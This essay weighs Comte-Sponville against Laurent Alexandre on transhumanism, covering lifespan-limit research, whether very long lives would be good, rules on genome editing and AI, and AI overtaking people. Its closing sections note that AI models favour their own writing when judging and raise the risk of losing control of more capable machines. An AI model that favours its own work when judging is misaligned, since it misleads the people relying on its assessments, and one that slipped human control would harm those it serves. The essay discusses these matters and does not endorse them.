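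He could still make the narrower claim that thought might depend on living tissue, or on a body with needs, just as digestion depends on the stomach's chemistry. A computer model of a stomach digests nothing. This claim is consistent with materialism, but it is a hypothesis about how brains work, and evidence could overturn it. It would justify doubts about ChatGPT without ruling out every possible machine, so he could be as undogmatic about machine thought as he is about God.

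Materialism is more useful to Comte-Sponville against the digital immortality that he remembers Alexandre defending. If a person is a living body, that person still dies even if the information in their brain is copied. Alexandre would have to show that a person is more like a program, which can move from one computer to another without loss. He could argue this and remain a materialist, since every program runs on a physical machine.

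The answer to Comte-Sponville's question about who would benefit from a successor to humanity also depends on whether machines can be conscious. If humans gave way to programs that felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the improvement. If the programs were conscious, they might enjoy it, and he would need to explain why human beings should come first.

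## Where they part and what the evidence shows

Comte-Sponville and Alexandre have made their cases mostly in separate texts, so neither has answered the other on most of the points that divide them. Researchers can test the points about what medicine and machines can do, but research helps much less with those about what people should want.

### Can medicine lengthen lives radically?

Alexandre expects NBIC technologies to let people live past the present limit of about 120 years, and he expects some people to live to a thousand. Comte-Sponville expects medicine to give people longer and healthier lives but not to prevent death, and he names no maximum age.

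Alexandre had to defend his forecast against researchers at IRMES, a French institute for biomedical research on sport. The newspaper that covered the dispute did not name their paper, but it was almost certainly *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* by Marck, Antero and colleagues (2017). They compared long-term records of sports results since 1896, the ages of the oldest people, and adult height. All three rose during the twentieth century and then flattened. Nobody had lived past 120 since Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at 122. The number of people over 110 had risen sharply, so someone would probably have broken her record if the limit were still far off. The researchers concluded that the oldest age people reach was levelling off at about 115 to 120.

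In his reply in Le Quotidien du Médecin, Alexandre called the study scientifically sound but absurd, because it ignored coming technology. He compared it to an 1830 forecast that nothing on land would ever go faster than a galloping horse, and said that people in the Middle Ages had been stuck at a barrier of 35 years for a thousand years. He also said he saw behind the study's environmental arguments a fundamentalist religion that considered living longer a sin.

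His examples do not support him well. The medieval figure of 35 was an average lowered by child deaths, and many people who survived childhood grew old. Marck and colleagues attribute most of the thirty years that rich countries gained in the twentieth century to falling child mortality, and saving children does not raise the age the oldest people reach. The railway beat the horse without making horses faster. By that analogy, technology would exceed the human lifespan by replacing the human body, the outcome Comte-Sponville opposes.

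Alexandre is right, however, that a plateau under existing medicine cannot show what new medicine might do. Marck and colleagues concede that a scientific breakthrough could shift the limits, though they call it meaningless to claim that most people will soon live for 200 to 500 years. Jean-François Toussaint of IRMES, a co-author of the paper, was less careful. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une réfutation non scientifique, selon le Pr Jean-François Toussaint*, he complained that Alexandre had never published a peer-reviewed study to support his theses. He also dismissed nanotechnology as hot air that had yet to treat a single disease, but within a few years doctors were giving people billions of doses of Covid-19 vaccine packed in fatty nanoparticles.

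Newer population research mostly counts against Alexandre's timetable. S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher, and his colleagues studied Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries from 1990 to 2019, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed in almost all of them. Even in Hong Kong, which has the longest-lived population in the world, they expect only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

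*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) tracks people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For those born between 1900 and 1938, average lifespan in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Using six forecasting methods, the researchers expect a rise of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per year of birth for those born between 1939 and 2000, and they expect no group to average 100. More than half of the slowdown occurs because so few children under five now die that their survival can improve little further.

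*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compares 450 regions of Western Europe and gives a more mixed picture. In the 1990s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019, the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. Alexandre's remark that someone who ages by a year comes only nine months closer to death was about right for men in the 1990s, but by 2018–2019 the figure was about ten months for men and eleven for women. The regions with the highest life expectancy still gained about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women, so the average can still rise elsewhere. These averages are weak evidence about the maximum human lifespan, and Ined, France's national institute for population studies, finds no proof that this limit is moving.

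None of these researchers could observe a treatment for ageing itself, because none existed. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, made this objection to Olshansky's paper. He agreed that medicine had not slowed ageing between 1990 and 2019, but pointed out that no one had put a strategy for doing so into practice. Biologists can slow ageing in animals. Worms, flies and mice live longer on restricted diets, and Lemaitre describes an experiment in which Cynthia Kenyon doubled the lifespan of a small worm by disabling one gene. When asked whether humans will one day live to 300, Mair says the only responsible answer is that he does not know yet.

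The first attempt to rejuvenate cells inside a human patient began in June 2026. In *World-first*, Ledford (2026) explains that Life Biosciences, an American company, uses a virus to carry three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain in people with glaucoma. The genes are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic. Together with a fourth gene, they can return an adult cell to a stem-cell-like state. The company leaves out the fourth gene and hopes to make old cells behave like young ones without losing their specialised function. The main fear is that some cells will turn cancerous.

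By October, three people had received the treatment. Park (2026) reports in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that it appeared safe and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. Three patients are too few to show that it works, and repairing an optic nerve does not lengthen a life. But the trial fits Alexandre's expectation that such techniques will arrive as treatments for particular diseases.

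A large trial in seventy-year-olds could show within about a decade whether a drug slows ageing. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, and a drug that slowed ageing would make that risk rise more slowly. Such a result would make a life of 150 years credible. Nobody could confirm before about 2900 that a person now alive will reach a thousand.

Comte-Sponville's argument does not depend on radical life extension failing, because people who lived for centuries would still be mortal and would still have to decide what to do with their time.

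### Would a much longer life be good?

Alexandre treats longer life as so plainly good that, according to Besnier, he took a refusal of immortality as a sign of depression. Comte-Sponville welcomes extra years but thinks people live better once they accept that they will die.

The best-known argument against endless life comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. He based it on a play by Karel Čapek, whose story Lauria retells in *Mort*, an introduction to the philosophy of death. Elina Makropulos has drunk an elixir of immortality and lived for more than three hundred years. She has become bored and indifferent, and wants only to die. Williams thought this would happen to anyone. People go on living for the sake of projects and attachments, and a person whose character stayed the same would eventually exhaust them. If the person's character kept changing, the one who enjoyed the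 distant future would have little in common with the one who had wanted to reach it.

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied that some pleasures are inexhaustible, such as those of art, love and friendship. People keep listening to music they have heard before. Larry Temkin doubted that this would be enough, since some people are already jaded at fifty. Fischer's view seems stronger for any length of life that medicine might provide, because these pleasures only need to last as long as the person does. Someone who tired of life at 300 could also refuse further treatment. Williams's argument applies to an endless life, and so to the digital immortality that Comte-Sponville remembers Alexandre defending, but hardly to a life of 150 years.

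Epicurus, one of Comte-Sponville's favourite authors, offers another reason not to want more time. He taught that death is nothing to us, because once we are dead there is nobody left to suffer. The usual reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would have had. Lauria gives the example of a man who never finds out that his wife is deceiving him, which is bad for him even though it causes him no pain. Comte-Sponville seems closer to the reply than to Epicurus. He called the rise in French life expectancy very good news, and it is hard to see why it would be if people lost nothing by dying at 25.

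*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* criticises both the philosophers Hans Jonas and Leon Kass, who called mortality a blessing, and transhumanists, who are sure that an ageless life would be better. The paper argues that no human can know which side is right, so it is irrational to devote ourselves to engineering agelessness. This is a good objection to anyone who is certain about life at 1,000. It is weaker against gradual extension, since a healthy ninety-year-old can judge whether another ten years would be welcome without having a view about eternity.

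The value of a longer life depends largely on people's health in the extra years. Lemaitre cites World Health Organization figures that put healthy life expectancy in Europe at about 63 for men and 64 for women, so people often spend their last fifteen years ill or disabled. Neither Comte-Sponville nor Alexandre would want to add more years like these.

Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister who once wrote a book with Comte-Sponville, takes a position between the two. In *À quoi bon vivre deux cents ans ?* (2019), he separates transhumanism from posthumanism, which he ties to the hypothesis that strong AI is possible, and considers what people might gain from longer lives. He draws the same line in *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?*, where he asks whether living for 150 years is possible and desirable, and dismisses posthumanism as fantasy. In a preface to an earlier book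 by Lemaitre, he welcomed a revolution that would lengthen youth and healthy life rather than old age. But he also fears an ideology in which people should do whatever they can do and the state should keep out of it, a fear shared by the reviewer who wrote *L'éternité et après* in Le Quotidien du Médecin.

Comte-Sponville quoted Ferry's preface with approval, and the two philosophers seem to agree almost entirely on longevity. They differ over the word "transhumanism", which Ferry uses for a project he can partly defend and Comte-Sponville uses for people who think they can abolish death. Some of the disagreement between Comte-Sponville and Alexandre is also about the word, since both favour treating the diseases of old age.

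If some people live to 150, others could ask them whether it was worth it. Their answers would be useful evidence about long lives, though the most discontented might have stopped treatment before reaching that age. Such a survey could not settle whether an endless life would be good, because everyone surveyed would have lived for only a finite time.

### Can people still choose?

In the debate that Gènéthique summarised, Alexandre told Testart that he did not think science could be stopped. Comte-Sponville wrote in his foreword for the Institut Diderot (2023) that it is up to us to decide, through morality, politics and law.

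The law on heritable genetic modification supports Comte-Sponville. Since 1994, France's Civil Code has forbidden undermining "the integrity of the human species" or altering genetic characteristics to modify a person's descendants, with an exception for research on genetic disease. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which France has ratified, allows changes to the human genome only if they are not intended to alter the genome of descendants. The European Union also bans clinical trials of gene therapies that would change the genes a patient passes on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls as embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

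These rules are largely untested, however, because no one can yet edit an embryo safely enough to attract many parents. Where a technique did promise a clear benefit, the rules diverged. Britain, which has not signed the Oviedo Convention, has allowed doctors since 2015 to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with a donor's. Girls born this way can pass the change on to their own children. Alexandre could cite this as an example of what he expects, because a country outside the convention allowed the change as a medical treatment to spare families a terrible disease.

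AI is a harder case because companies and governments gain so much from being ahead. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading company agreed to the pause.

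This is what we would expect from Alexandre's argument about competition. A company can still decide to wait, but its decision does not bind its rivals, so a delay at one company may slow the field very little. Comte-Sponville had written that the decision should be made worldwide "if possible", and with AI a great deal depends on whether it is possible.

A lasting agreement among the leading companies and states to slow down, with inspections that caught cheating, would be strong evidence against inevitability. It would also be strong evidence if France kept its ban after another country had shown that it could safely raise children's intelligence by editing embryos. If France dropped the ban within a few years, Alexandre would have been right about the kind of pressure he describes.

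### What follows if AI surpasses people?

Alexandre thinks people who fall behind AI will lose their power, and perhaps their safety, so they must raise their own intelligence. Comte-Sponville has written too little about AI for anyone to be sure of his answer, but his humanism of finitude implies that people need not become something else because a machine outperforms them.

Alexandre's forecast that AI will surpass nearly all humans in 2027 seems less far-fetched now than it would have a few years ago. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AI systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The next year, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, and AI has become more capable since. When Comte-Sponville judged in 2023 that ChatGPT's writing was flat but not stupid, he was assessing a much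 weaker technology.

AI models are less reliable at work that has no answer key, such as writing a research report. They may stop at a first attempt or miss the most important finding, and when they judge writing, they tend to favour their own.

One likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds, whereas a person has to judge whether a report includes the important point. AI may therefore overtake people at different tasks in different years, with no single date on which it surpasses human intelligence. Alexandre's forecast still has a year to run, and he could make it testable by naming the tasks on which AI must beat nearly everyone by the end of 2027.

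Even a clear result on a test of capability would show only what a person or machine can do, and people do not normally take that as a measure of how much someone matters. A brilliant mathematician has no stronger claim to a doctor's care than a child who cannot add. If worth rose with intelligence, people would already differ in worth without AI, and Alexandre's gentle people with Down's syndrome would be worth less than he is. Anyone who concludes from AI's successes that humans matter less is assuming that intelligence is what makes them matter, and no test of capability can establish that.

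Capability does affect wages, military strength and who can overrule whom, and Alexandre's warning is mostly about these. Humans took the chimpanzees' forests because they could, not because anyone had shown that chimpanzees were worthless. So even if Comte-Sponville is right that people do not need to surpass themselves to matter, they would still need some way to keep control of machines more capable than they are, and he does not suggest one in his forewords.
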